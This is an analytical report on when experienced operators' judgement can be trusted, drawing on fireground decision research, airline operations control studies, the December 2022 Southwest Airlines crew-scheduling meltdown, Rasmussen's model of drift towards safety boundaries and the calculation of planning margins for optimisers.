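In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began studying how fire commanders choose what to do when they have only seconds to decide. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) proposed the recognition-primed decision model to explain these choices. Commanders at a fire have far too little time to follow the method in textbook theories, which is to list the options, score each one on several criteria and pick the highest total.

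The commander starts with cues, such as the colour of the smoke. He uses these cues, his goals and his understanding of what is driving the fire to recognise a type of fire he has met many times. He then expects certain things to happen next, and a typical action comes to mind. He considers actions one at a time rather than comparing them. If there is time, he imagines carrying the action out and goes ahead if it seems to work. If he sees a snag, he adjusts the action, or turns to the next typical one if he cannot fix it.

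The expectations remain useful after he has acted. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water had been reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was further inside and sent a crew to the roof to let out the heat. They reported that part of the roof felt spongy. He went up to feel it himself, because all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced people, and then ordered everyone off.

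Another case shows how a commander considers options one at a time. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down, barely conscious, from the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason, then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, because it could be attached from behind. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was sized for a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. People who decide this way find an action that ought to work, but may never think of the best one.

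The researchers interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 demanding incidents, most of them recent. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. At 127 of these (81%), the officer recognised the situation and acted without weighing another option. Officers deliberately compared options at 18 and had to devise a new course of action at 11. They made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

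A fire at an oil pumping station took a week to contain, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They made only 10 of their 22 decisions by recognition, compared with 117 of 134 (87%) in the other incidents. They often decided as a group and eventually brought in consultants.

The 81% probably overstates how often commanders pass over a real alternative. They rarely felt that they were deciding anything, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an option or ask what a foolish novice might have done. The accounts also came from memory, and the researchers did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. On the other hand, the researchers had chosen difficult incidents and asked about comparisons first, which should have revealed any that took place. The study's main limit for this report is that it examined how commanders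 decided, not whether they were right.

### Confidence and the two conditions for skill

Klein had spent his career studying how experts succeed, while Daniel Kahneman had studied people's mistakes. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on most points. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concluded that an expert's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether she is right.

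As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict their performance. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidates. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

Confidence in a judgement depends more on whether the pieces of information fit together than on how good they are. A controller who hears from three departments that an aircraft will be ready at three o'clock may feel certain, even if all three got the time from the same optimistic supervisor. People also cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from long practice or from a crude rule of thumb.

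Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at how the person could have acquired the skill. They set two conditions:

1. **Stable regularities.** The signs that people can observe must be reliably related to what happens next, or to the results of what they do.
2. **Practice with feedback.** The person must have had prolonged practice, and must have found out quickly and clearly how things turned out.

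An uncertain environment can still meet the first condition. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill shows over a season. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the condition, and even highly experienced specialists have done no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. A controller who believes a station is slow and always gives it extra time may be making a milder version of this mistake if the staff use all the time they are given.

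Both conditions apply to tasks, so a person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe that most professionals have it.

### Applying the conditions to four kinds of decision

**Separating aircraft** comes closest to meeting both conditions. Aircraft turn, climb and slow down in predictable ways. An air traffic controller who turns one aircraft to pass behind another can see on the display within a minute or two whether the gap is opening, and she does this many times in a shift. Several studies have found that controllers in their first five years after certification are more prone to separation errors than those with longer experience, as one would expect if practice teaches them something. The feedback is incomplete, however,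 because the controller does not find out whether the aircraft would have passed safely anyway, so she may never learn which of her instructions were unnecessary.

Recovering an airline schedule partly meets the conditions. Feigh and Pritchett (2007), in *Airline Command and Control*, observed operations managers at four American airlines for more than 80 hours. The problems the managers faced resembled earlier ones but were often one-off events. If the same aircraft developed the same fault in Cleveland a week later, the weather, the reserve crews and the spare aircraft would all be different.

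Some judgements in this job get clearer feedback than others. A controller who predicts that a repair will finish at four o'clock knows soon after four whether she was right. If she cancels one flight to protect three others, she sees how the three turn out but never learns what would have happened if she had kept the fourth. Several people also contribute to each recovery, which makes it hard to credit or blame one person's judgement. Her forecasts may therefore deserve more trust than her choices between plans.

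An airline operations controller gets less practice with large disruptions than with small ones. *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control* (Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens, 2015) describes a European airline where decision makers faced a large disruption only one to three times a year. The airline had no formal process for giving them feedback afterwards.

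Diagnosing a rare plant fault usually meets the first condition but not the second. Physical laws make faults behave in regular ways, but an operator who sees a particular fault once in ten years cannot learn its signs from experience. She may also mistake it for a more common one. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Operators cut back the emergency supply because one instrument showed a high water level, which they had learned to treat as a sign of too much water. A simulator can provide the missing practice and feedback, but only if its designers thought of the fault and modelled it correctly.

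**Judgement in a once-in-a-career emergency** cannot meet the second condition, because any feedback comes too late to use. Crews can practise parts of the response, such as flying by hand or shutting down an engine. However, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which pilots had difficulty with abnormal events that came unexpectedly and took a different form from those in routine training. They add that as aircraft become more reliable, crews have fewer surprises to learn from.

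### What studies of airline controllers have found

Research on operations controllers is limited, but much of it agrees that they draw heavily on disruptions they have been through, as the Brazilian study *Airline Disruption Management* notes. Peter Bruce, who spent 16 years as a controller before becoming an academic, has done some of the most detailed work.

*Using Simulations to Investigate decision-making in Airline Operations*, by Bruce and Gray, describes how a researcher studied the decisions controllers make during disruptions. He first tried questionnaires and observation with six controllers. This failed because they could not stop to answer questions during a disruption, some disruptions lasted several shifts, and no two people faced the same problem. He then turned to simulations, giving 52 controllers from five control centres in the Asia-Pacific region a laminated display of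 an invented airline's schedule and three increasingly complex disruptions. They worked alone and thought aloud, while he answered their questions and introduced new difficulties, such as a sudden maintenance failure.

Controllers who had worked in crew rostering tended to give priority to crew problems, while those who had worked in ground handling turned first to airport congestion and aircraft handling problems. Bruce and Gray call these findings preliminary, give no figures for them, and do not regard the tendency as necessarily bad. A former rosterer may see a crew problem sooner than her colleagues. But if she always starts there, she may find a legal crew for the late aircraft and only then discover that the replacement aircraft has no gate. An airline could reduce this risk by putting people from different backgrounds on the same shift.

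These simulations cannot show whether the more experienced controllers decided better. Bruce's book *Understanding Decision-making Processes in Airline Operations Control* (2011) explains that problems in a control centre typically have several acceptable solutions, so he compared how people reached their decisions and did not analyse the decisions themselves. Working alone also changed the task. One man with two years in the job felt he should have an immediate answer, but could not solve the problem without his co-workers.

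Around 2010, Bruce was developing a training simulator that would estimate the cost of each option, including those the controller rejected. Swinburne University of Technology's *Flight sim for airline controllers* says that staff could also review decisions from real disruptions in later training sessions. The simulator would give controllers feedback on rejected plans, which their daily work cannot provide, although the value of that feedback would depend on how realistic the estimates were.

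Richters and colleagues compared the quality of decisions by asking 15 controllers and duty managers to plan for an unfamiliar combination of problems during heavy winter weather. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of experience in airline operations control. Two highly proficient decision makers from the same airline ranked the 15 plans. The researchers also classified each step in the participants' thinking. Some steps followed the full sequence of analysis, from noticing a fact to working out its effects, setting a goal and planning actions. Others were shortcuts, such as going straight from a fact to an action.

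About 69% of the steps were shortcuts. Participants who used more explicit analysis tended to produce worse plans, although many researchers assume that people need such analysis to deal with an unfamiliar problem. The correlation was −0.52, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Richters and colleagues suggest that the better planners divided the storm into problems they already knew, such as late departures, crews short of hours and airfields that close at night, and then adapted the familiar solutions until they worked together.

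This finding favours experienced judgement, but the evidence is slight. With only 15 people, the correlation barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The judges may also have preferred plans like the ones they would have made, and one of them had taken part in the experiment two years earlier. People may analyse step by step because they are stuck, in which case telling them to trust their instincts would not improve their plans.

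### How much experienced people differ

If experience reliably led to the right answer, people with similar experience should mostly agree on the same case. Managers at the airline in the Richters study had noticed that decisions in comparable major disruptions produced very different results. The simulator experiments that Woltjer and colleagues analysed provide clearer evidence because every crew faced the same emergency. All were airline crews, although their hours of experience may have differed.

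In the first experiment, crews flying a Boeing 747 faced a change of wind on approach, then an autopilot fault, then a bird strike. The strike stopped one of the four engines and damaged two others, which surged until the crew reduced thrust. Industry experts had listed the actions they expected crews to take. Nine crews carried out between 14% and 71% of the expected actions for managing the engines, and between none and 75% of those for the second approach. The researchers had picked these nine from the lower and higher ends of the scores, so a typical pair of crews would differ less.

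In the second experiment, crews took off from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330 and had an engine problem followed by a lightning strike, which caused further faults. A storm was moving towards Amsterdam, where the crosswinds would be strong and the airport was likely to close. Four of the nine crews compared landed there. The other five landed at Brussels, one of them after two failed attempts at Amsterdam. The crews that chose Brussels generally collected information early and considered where the flight should end. Some of the Amsterdam crews became absorbed in immediate tasks and discussed where to land only when close to the airport. Others decided quickly after looking at little except the Amsterdam weather.

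Two controllers can disagree about which flights to cancel and both make acceptable choices. In the A330 case, however, the experts' list of desirable actions included not landing at Amsterdam. If they were right, only five of the nine crews made the right decision about where to land. When a case has one good answer, wide disagreement limits how often experienced people can be right on average, however confident they are.

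### Telling earned judgement from habit

An employer can use the two conditions to test judgement, as long as it considers one kind of decision at a time. Four questions cover most of what it needs to know:

1. Do cases that look alike usually end alike? If not, nobody can have learned to read them.
2. How many such cases has this person handled, and how recently?
3. Did she find out how they ended, including the ones in which she did nothing?
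4. Does her decision change when the relevant facts change?

The fourth question is the best way to detect a habit. Suppose a former crew planner works through 40 simulated disruptions, and crew hours are the main obstacle in 20 of them. If she starts with the crews in 18 of those 20 cases and in only 4 of the other 20, she is responding to the situation. If that 4 were 17, she would be following a habit. She may not notice the habit, because she will remember the 18 times when the crews were the right place to start.

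The employer can also repeat a few cases some weeks later with different flight numbers. Kahneman and Klein note that people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions, and a person who does this regularly cannot be relying on a stable skill. Confidence is not part of the test, and years of service matter only for the practice and feedback they provided.

### Rare events

The test is hardest to pass in emergencies, which are often what people who defend experienced judgement have in mind. The rarer the event, the less practice anyone has had with it. An operator who has handled one major refinery fire has had only one chance to learn from such an event, and may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

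Klein replies, in his joint paper with Kahneman, that recognising a situation as abnormal is part of expertise. Some physicians, for instance, realise that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. People can acquire this skill without practice with a particular rare event, because years of ordinary work teach them what normal looks like.

One of the fireground cases supports him. A firefighter led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire, but it had less effect than he expected. He noticed that the house was very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues concluded that he had noticed a mismatch with the fires he knew.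 They found only three such mismatches among the 156 decisions, so the evidence is limited.

The reply is also stronger for noticing trouble than for dealing with it. In the burning house, leaving was enough. A crew with three damaged engines may recognise at once that the situation is new to them, but they still have to choose where and how to land, and the simulator crews differed widely in how well they handled such problems. An abnormal situation can also look familiar. At Three Mile Island, the water level matched a pattern that the operators knew, so their experience led them towards the wrong action. An experienced operator's sense that something is wrong is therefore a good reason to stop or to gain time, even in a situation that nobody has met before, but her first idea of what to do about it needs more checking.

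## Disruption and the facts a plan leaves out

An experienced controller may choose better than the software mainly because she knows a fact that nobody has entered into it, rather than because of her skill. The disruption context consists of the facts that affect a decision today but appear in neither the plan nor the data feed. Some of these facts take an expert to interpret, but many do not. For example, anyone who knew that the toilets on the replacement aircraft were out of order would hesitate to send it on a four-hour flight.

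Some of the context is missing because the data are stale or wrong. For example, the screen may show an aircraft ready at 15:00 because a mechanic gave that estimate at noon, but he has since found a second fault. In that case, somebody only has to correct the record. Other facts are never recorded. If half the baggage loaders at a station are off with flu, the controller finds out by telephone, because none of the airline's systems has a field for that. The airline could add fields, but it would have to guess in advance which facts will matter.

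Goals also shift during the day. In the morning an airline may want every flight to leave on time. By late afternoon, with storms over its main airport, it may accept long delays as long as passengers get home, and by evening it may care mostly about having aircraft and crews in the right cities for the next day. An optimiser keeps minimising the same costs until somebody changes them.

Finally, a decision made now affects the options available later. If a controller uses the only spare aircraft at two o'clock, she will not have it at eight. The optimiser's model may not extend to eight, or it may assume the evening will go as planned.

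### Work as written and work as done

Manuals describe who makes each decision, whom they must inform and what they should do when a flight is late. This is work as written, which safety researchers often call "work as imagined". Work as done is what people do on the shift. Developers often start from the manuals because these are available and already look like rules, so a tool can match the procedures closely but still fit poorly with what staff do.

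In an airline's schedule, for example, a reserve crew can replace the crew on any flight. In practice, schedulers may go to some trouble to keep it free in case something worse happens later. A program given only the written purpose will assign the reserve crew to the first flight that needs one. Work as done is not always better than the written plan, though, because it also includes skipping steps when people are busy.

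### Inside a Brazilian control centre

*Airline Disruption Management*, which Lucas Fogaça and three colleagues published in 2022, describes how staff actually worked at a major Brazilian airline. The airline operated about 900 flights a day to 130 destinations with just over 100 aircraft, and around 100 people in 13 specialities worked in its control centre. The researchers made four five-day visits and observed the staff for more than 240 hours, by day and night. They read the manuals, 44 bulletins and 20 safety alerts to learn how managers expected the work to go. They also spoke informally with 26 employees and recorded 18 interviews about how people manage disruptions. In eight more interviews, they used the critical decision method to reconstruct the hardest disruptions of experienced specialists' careers.

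To put all this together, they used the functional resonance analysis method. A function here is any activity that produces something other people need, such as an estimate of when a repair will finish. The analyst records each function's inputs, outputs, timing, controls, preconditions and resources, and links two functions wherever one depends on the other. The analyst then asks how each output can vary, for instance by arriving late or not at all, and traces the effects through the links. Small variations can combine into a large problem, which is the "resonance" in the name. A repair estimate that is half an hour out may do no harm by itself, but it can lead to a cancelled flight if the crew waiting for the aircraft is also close to its limit on hours.

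The map had 17 functions in seven groups: flight dispatch, maintenance, crews, passengers, the operations controller, supervision, and functions outside the centre such as airport staff. Eight managers and specialists checked it. The operations controller had the most links, but many links bypassed her. Some specialists made local decisions without clearing them with the controllers or reporting them afterwards. Software that learned only from the controllers' decisions would miss these local decisions, some of which the controllers also miss.

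Staff kept asking for updated times, particularly from airports that had caused trouble before, rather than waiting for alarms. One interviewee called the airport staff the centre's "eyes and ears". The airline also had staff in the government centre that manages air traffic, where they could hear about a blocked runway before the rest of the airline did.

They had good reason to keep asking. Maintenance controllers sometimes passed on incomplete information or a wrong diagnosis, and their estimates of repair times were often imprecise, partly because the manuals were in English. Inexperienced staff at remote airports became absorbed in a problem and forgot to tell the centre about it. Delays could also overlap in the system so that everything looked fine while the lateness spread through a series of flights.

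One recovery strategy, the "priority operation", made the data worse. A supervisor temporarily moves most of an airport's staff, including people who sell tickets or check in luggage, to turning round a single aircraft. This can save up to 10 minutes of a 30-minute stop, but it may leave nobody entering flight information, so the control centre gets less warning of the next problem. The airport's records are therefore likely to be least complete when it is in difficulty, which is also when they would be most useful to a learned model.

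Fogaça and colleagues identified five mechanisms by which the staff removed disruptions, or prevented them, and rebuilt the airline's buffers of spare time, crews and aircraft:

1. Specialists in every area made decisions, often after a quick word with a colleague. Less experienced people borrowed expertise from senior ones, whatever their speciality.
2. Everyone looked for early signs of trouble while the operation was still running normally.
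3. Staff continually rebalanced resources. Schedulers preferred to give a flight to an arriving crew with legal hours left, and to keep the reserves. Another team then replenished the reserves for the following days. Airport staff tried to have the first flights of the morning ready ten minutes early, to absorb later delays.
4. During a disruption, staff created resources by giving something up. On one evening they cancelled a flight that was ready to leave on time and sent its passengers, just over 100 of them, to a hotel. The aircraft went to another airport with a new crew, and more than 500 people there and elsewhere completed their journeys on schedule.
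5. They drew on a repertoire of strategies that had worked before. The researchers rarely saw a completely new solution, and the repertoire consisted of answers to small problems, which staff combined to deal with large ones.

Experienced people did not all have the same context. On a day when bad weather closed several airports, a captain decided to divert to another airport near his destination so that the passengers could finish the journey by road. The crew were close to their daily limit on hours and would have had to rest for 12 hours after landing, in a place with no accommodation. The airline also needed the aircraft at its hub for four more flights that night. The operations controllers asked the captain to return to the hub. His plan was sensible for his own flight, but it would have disrupted the wider schedule, which he could not see.

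Work as done can also become work as written. A freight aircraft's landing gear once collapsed, and the aircraft blocked the only runway at an airline's main hub for days. The control centre moved flights, crews, parts and mechanics to smaller airports in the region and linked those airports to the hub with regular shuttles. The airline later formally adopted the strategy for all its hubs. A developer could put such a plan into software today, but could not have done so before somebody improvised it.

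The researchers concluded that disruption management will need human decisions for the foreseeable future, because most of the necessary strategies and negotiations cannot be defined in advance. Their evidence is more limited than this conclusion, since they studied one airline, did not measure how much delay the five mechanisms saved, and did not compare the staff with any software. Much of the work they saw was staff making up for late or wrong data, and better reporting would reduce the need for it. Encouragingly, the Brazilian team showed no bias towards the problems they knew from earlier jobs, unlike the controllers in Peter Bruce's simulations. Fogaça and colleagues attributed this to the mixture of backgrounds on each shift.

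### The price of a spare aircraft

The Brazilian schedulers saved their reserve crews without calculating what the reserves were worth. An invented example shows how they might have calculated it. An inbound aircraft is late. Waiting for it would cost the airline 12,200 euros, while using the spare aircraft would cost 3,600, so the optimiser picks the spare and saves 8,600.

The controller sees storms building to the west. She knows that the spare is the only cover for the last flight that can leave before the airport's night curfew. Losing that flight would cost 40,000 euros. Let p be the chance that the flight will need the spare tonight, and assume that the spare would certainly save the flight if it were still there. Then

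expected cost of using the spare now = 3,600 + 40,000p

cost of waiting = 12,200

The spare is the better choice only if 3,600 + 40,000p is less than 12,200, so p must be below 8,600/40,000, or 21.5%.

If the chance is 10%, using the spare costs 7,600 euros on average, which is 4,600 less than waiting. If it is 30%, using the spare costs 15,600, which is 3,400 more than waiting. The controller only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 21.5%. This threshold depends on the assumptions. If the storms would stop the flight one time in five even with the spare available, keeping the spare saves only 32,000p euros on average, and the threshold rises to about 27%.

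So the controller's knowledge enters the decision as a probability, which a developer can model once she has stated it. The optimiser would add 40,000 times that probability to the cost of any plan that uses the last spare before the curfew flight. The airline already has the flight schedule, the curfew and the position of the spare, and it can buy the weather forecast. To estimate the probability, an analyst could take past evenings with similar forecasts and count how often the last flight needed another aircraft. If it needed one on 18 evenings out of 60, the probability is about 30%. The airline could also check the controller's estimates by seeing whether the flight needs the spare on about three in ten of the evenings when she says 30%.

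The calculation can also show that she is wrong to keep the spare. If the chance is only 6% on ordinary evenings, keeping the spare is worth 2,400 euros, and a controller who always keeps it gives up 8,600 euros for that protection. The Brazilian schedulers may have saved too many reserve crews or too few, and the study does not show which.

Software that recognises what is scarce today is harder to build. Tonight it is a spare aircraft, and tomorrow it may be the only mechanic at a station who can sign off a certain repair. Developers can simulate the rest of the day many times, with different storms and breakdowns, and choose the plan with the lowest average cost, so they do not have to foresee each case. The simulations put a value on every resource in the model, but the mechanic is included only if somebody has listed him. Airlines can find such omissions by reviewing past decisions.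 Staff at the Qantas control centre, for instance, review recent events and how they made their decisions each month. A review could also record which facts the software lacked.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest Airlines lost track of where its own crews were during a disruption in the winter of 2022–23. Between 21 December and 2 January, it cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023). The department imposed a $140 million penalty, but its findings concern an overwhelmed call centre, late notice of cancellations and slow refunds. It made no finding about the crew software, and it closed an investigation into unrealistic scheduling without reaching a conclusion. Southwest denied that it had broken the law.

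The explanation of the collapse itself therefore comes from people with a stake in it. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, testified to a Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), and Casey Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, testified at the same hearing. Their accounts differ on blame but largely agree on the sequence of events.

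Winter Storm Elliott hit Denver and Chicago Midway, Southwest's two largest stations, harder than forecast. The airline cancelled almost all its flights at Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of the 23rd, and at Midway from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. A quarter of its crews start work at these two airports. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights around the country, known as pairings. A crew that could not leave Denver on the first day was also missing from its flights in other cities on the second and third.

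Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. As the storm moved east, communication broke down between the operations control centre, the stations and the crew schedulers, and the airline cancelled flights in quick succession, close to departure. Each cancellation could break several pairings, and the schedulers fell behind in recording the changes.

The airline used two programs for recovery. Murray testified that the first, Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews, so it produced a plan that the available crews could not fly. The second, SkySolver, found crews for flights that lacked them, and its answers could contradict Baker's. Watterson told the Senate that the crew software never stopped working, but it could reassign crews only while their recorded schedules were up to date, and the records fell behind. It had no function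 for clearing a large backlog of broken pairings. Murray quotes the airline's chief executive, Bob Jordan, as saying in an interview that the technology was "having to solve problems that were already in the past".

People took over the matching, but they were missing the same facts. According to Murray, schedulers tracked crew members by hand and assigned them with pencil and paper, while pilots waited on the phone for hours to report where they were. By 24 December the schedulers had told the dispatchers that they could not take any more enquiries. The crew hotel booking system also fell behind, so some crews had nowhere to rest and could not be ready for their next flights. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers.

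On 26 December, managers stopped trying to repair the schedule flight by flight. They cancelled about two-thirds of flights for the next three days, running some 1,500 a day compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, and used the time to get aircraft and crews to the right places. Southwest returned to a normal schedule on 30 December with few problems. The union objected to the method. Murray testified that the airline cancelled any flight the system showed as having no crew, which separated more crews from their aircraft, and he counted 517 empty flights over the whole disruption.

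### Whether better data was the cure

Much of the evidence suggests that Southwest lacked accurate data and connected systems, and that more human judgement would not have helped. Defenders of judgement can still point out that software failed and that managers ended the crisis. But Southwest had pilots and aircraft and lacked a reliable record that matched them, and even a scheduler with thirty years' experience cannot choose the best crew for a flight from Nashville without knowing who is in Nashville. Murray also testified that other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble. If so, the program was adequate when an airline's records and procedures kept pace with events.

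The airline itself put less weight on data. At the hearing (U.S. Senate Commerce Committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023), Watterson named poor preparation for winter as the root cause and said a fix to the crew software would go live the next day. In July 2023, after a review with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Southwest Airlines (2023) listed three root causes: too little winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and poor communication between teams. The equipment shortage helps explain why the cancellations began, but the failures of records and communication better explain why they continued for days after the two airports reopened.

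Judgement had failed too, mainly among managers. In October 2021, a smaller breakdown that began with thunderstorms in Florida had left the airline unable to manage its crews and led to more than 2,200 cancellations. On 7 November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that one thunderstorm could cause "a complete meltdown". As a union leader he had reasons to criticise management, but he made the prediction six weeks before the storm. Experienced people knew about the weakness, but their knowledge did not change the decisions.

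The timing of the reset also mattered. According to Watterson, the disruption had become a crew-scheduling problem by 24 December, but managers did not make the large cut until the 26th. The later review found that the airline had needed objective criteria for deciding when to escalate its response. Southwest recovered using the old software, which it did not upgrade until six weeks later, so a human decision did end the crisis. But cutting up to 2,500 flights a day for three days meant as many as 7,500 cancellations, and an earlier cut might have been smaller.

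Southwest Airlines' changes cover both data and decisions. Its supplier extended the crew software so that it could work through a backlog of broken schedules. Southwest trained extra staff to join the schedulers at short notice, improved electronic messages to crews, and set dashboard thresholds for escalating problems. It put network planning and daily operations under one senior leader, and ordered more de-icing trucks, engine covers and heaters. In March 2023, it promised to integrate its decisions on recovering aircraft and crews, which Baker and SkySolver had handled separately.

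The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) has since excused Southwest from paying the last $11 million of its penalty, because the airline had invested $112.4 million in its control centre, including optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery. The department noted that, among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest had risen from sixth for punctuality and eighth for completing its flights in 2022 to third on both measures in the first nine months of 2025. It attributed the improvement to the airline's investments, particularly those in the control centre.

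The rankings are weak evidence for this. The 2022 figures include the collapse, in which Southwest cancelled 16,700 flights by the union's count. That is more than 1% of a year's schedule, even at 4,000 flights a day. Watterson also told the Senate that Southwest had ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, before the crew software was upgraded. Annual rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, when the old system worked too. A better test would run the new software on the December 2022 records, with the same delays in updating them, and measure how long it took to find crews.

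The rival reading is still right about the main failure. When the missing context is a fact the airline could have recorded, such as a crew's location, better data will help more than better judgement. But connected systems would have passed the same outdated crew records from one program to another. Southwest also needed enough people to keep the records current, and managers willing to cut the schedule before the records became useless.

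Southwest Airlines has since given up some of its slack. In its results for 2025, it reported new technology that had made it more reliable, but also shorter stops between flights and overnight flying to get more use out of its aircraft. Shorter stops leave the recovery tools less spare time to absorb late arrivals. Other systems can still halt the operation. *More than 1,200 Southwest Airlines flights delayed after software outage* (Duke, 2026) reports that the outage, on 9 October 2026, prevented staff from checking bags and boarding passengers. According to its supplier Amazon, Southwest plans to run entirely on cloud computing by 2028 and is expanding its use of AI agents, including in operations. An agent that reassigns crews will need data on where they are, just as SkySolver did.

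## Safety margins and the difference between meeting a limit and being safe

Southwest's shorter stops are legal, but they leave less slack. Operators face the same trade-off whenever they decide how close to run to a limit, a value set by rule or design that they must not cross. For example, in the airspace where British controllers train, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

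Two aircraft that pass 4.9 miles apart have broken the 5-mile limit, but they are still a long way from colliding, because the people who set the limit left room for errors and slow reactions. That margin is the same every day, so a controller who expects a thunderstorm to make aircraft turn unpredictably may plan for them to pass 8 miles apart, adding 3 miles for that day's conditions.

Fuel has the same layers. US rules require a domestic flight to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if the weather requires one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Those 45 minutes are a built-in margin that dispatchers don't expect a normal flight to use. A dispatcher who foresees a queue at the destination adds more fuel.

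A plan can meet every limit and still leave too little margin, because the aircraft may not perform as the plan predicts and the people who set the limits may not have anticipated the conditions that day.

### How operations move towards the limit

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why organisations with sensible rules and several layers of protection still have large accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond the first, and staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

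People have a good deal of freedom inside this space, and they keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But managers press for lower costs, which pushes the work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push it towards the third boundary.

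People may not notice that their safety margin is shrinking. Hazardous plants and transport systems usually have several defences against the same accident, so an operator who skips one check sees nothing happen. The remaining margin depends on whether people in other departments have skipped their checks too. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, passenger numbers, the harbour and the timetable had each reduced the margin. The people who made these decisions were each trying to run their own part economically and could not see the combined effect.

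A dispute at American Airlines shows what the cost pressure can look like. Occupational Health & Safety's *APA Sides with Dispatchers in Aircraft Fuel Load Dispute* (2008) reports that the pilots' union defended dispatchers against discipline over the amount of fuel they loaded. Its president complained of "a drive toward minimum standards". The union had its own disputes with management, but the incentive he described is real. Carrying less fuel saves a little money on every flight, while the drawback affects the few flights that have to divert.

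Rasmussen drew his account largely from accident investigations, including those of the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters. Investigators study organisations that crossed the boundary, so their reports can't show how many others moved towards it and stopped. The account also gives no way to measure how close an organisation is to the boundary.

He was sceptical of simply widening margins, because people adapt to the extra room and use it up, as some drivers may do with anti-lock brakes. Safety campaigns counteract this, but only while somebody keeps them going. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. In his view, working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding large margins that wear away unpredictably. This is a reason to want better software, since a tool that displays the remaining margin makes the boundary easier to see.

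### Why an optimiser plans up to the limit

An organisation may take years to drift to the boundary, but an optimiser can reach it on its first run. It searches for the cheapest plan that meets its constraints, and a plan that barely meets a constraint counts the same as one that meets it with a wide margin.

Suppose one aircraft must turn to pass behind another, and each extra mile between them uses 6 kilograms of fuel. If d is the planned distance in miles, the optimiser must minimise 6d subject to d ≥ 5, so the answer is exactly 5. Passing at 5.1 miles would use more fuel and, in the optimiser's model, would be no safer. For the same reason, a crew due to finish ten minutes within their permitted hours is as acceptable in the model as a crew with three hours left. The optimiser leaves extra room only where the plan that minimises its objective happens to include it.

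If the forecast is equally likely to err in either direction, a plan that separates aircraft by exactly 5 miles will break the limit about half the time, unless a controller steps in. Developers can prevent this by setting the constraint higher than the limit, or by adding a penalty that rises as aircraft get closer. Either way, someone has to decide how much extra distance to ask for.

### Calculating a margin

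A standard formula gives the answer when forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let L be the limit and σ the standard deviation of the forecast error, which measures its typical size. Let z be the number of standard deviations of caution. Then

planned value ≥ L + zσ

The actual distance equals the planned distance plus an error that averages zero. The chance that it falls below the limit L is Φ((L − planned distance)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The highest acceptable chance of a violation therefore determines z, the number of standard deviations by which the planned distance exceeds L. For a chance of 1 in 10,000, z is about 3.72.

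With a limit of 5 miles and a σ of 0.5 miles, the margin is 3.72 × 0.5, or about 1.9 miles, so the controller should plan for 6.9 miles. If σ is 1 mile, the margin is about 3.7 miles, and she should plan for 8.7 miles.

Now suppose a storm doubles σ from its ordinary value of 0.5 to 1, but the tool still uses 0.5. The screen looks the same and the tool still recommends 6.9 miles, which is now less than two standard deviations above the limit. The chance of a violation is about 1 in 32, some 300 times what the airline or controller had accepted.

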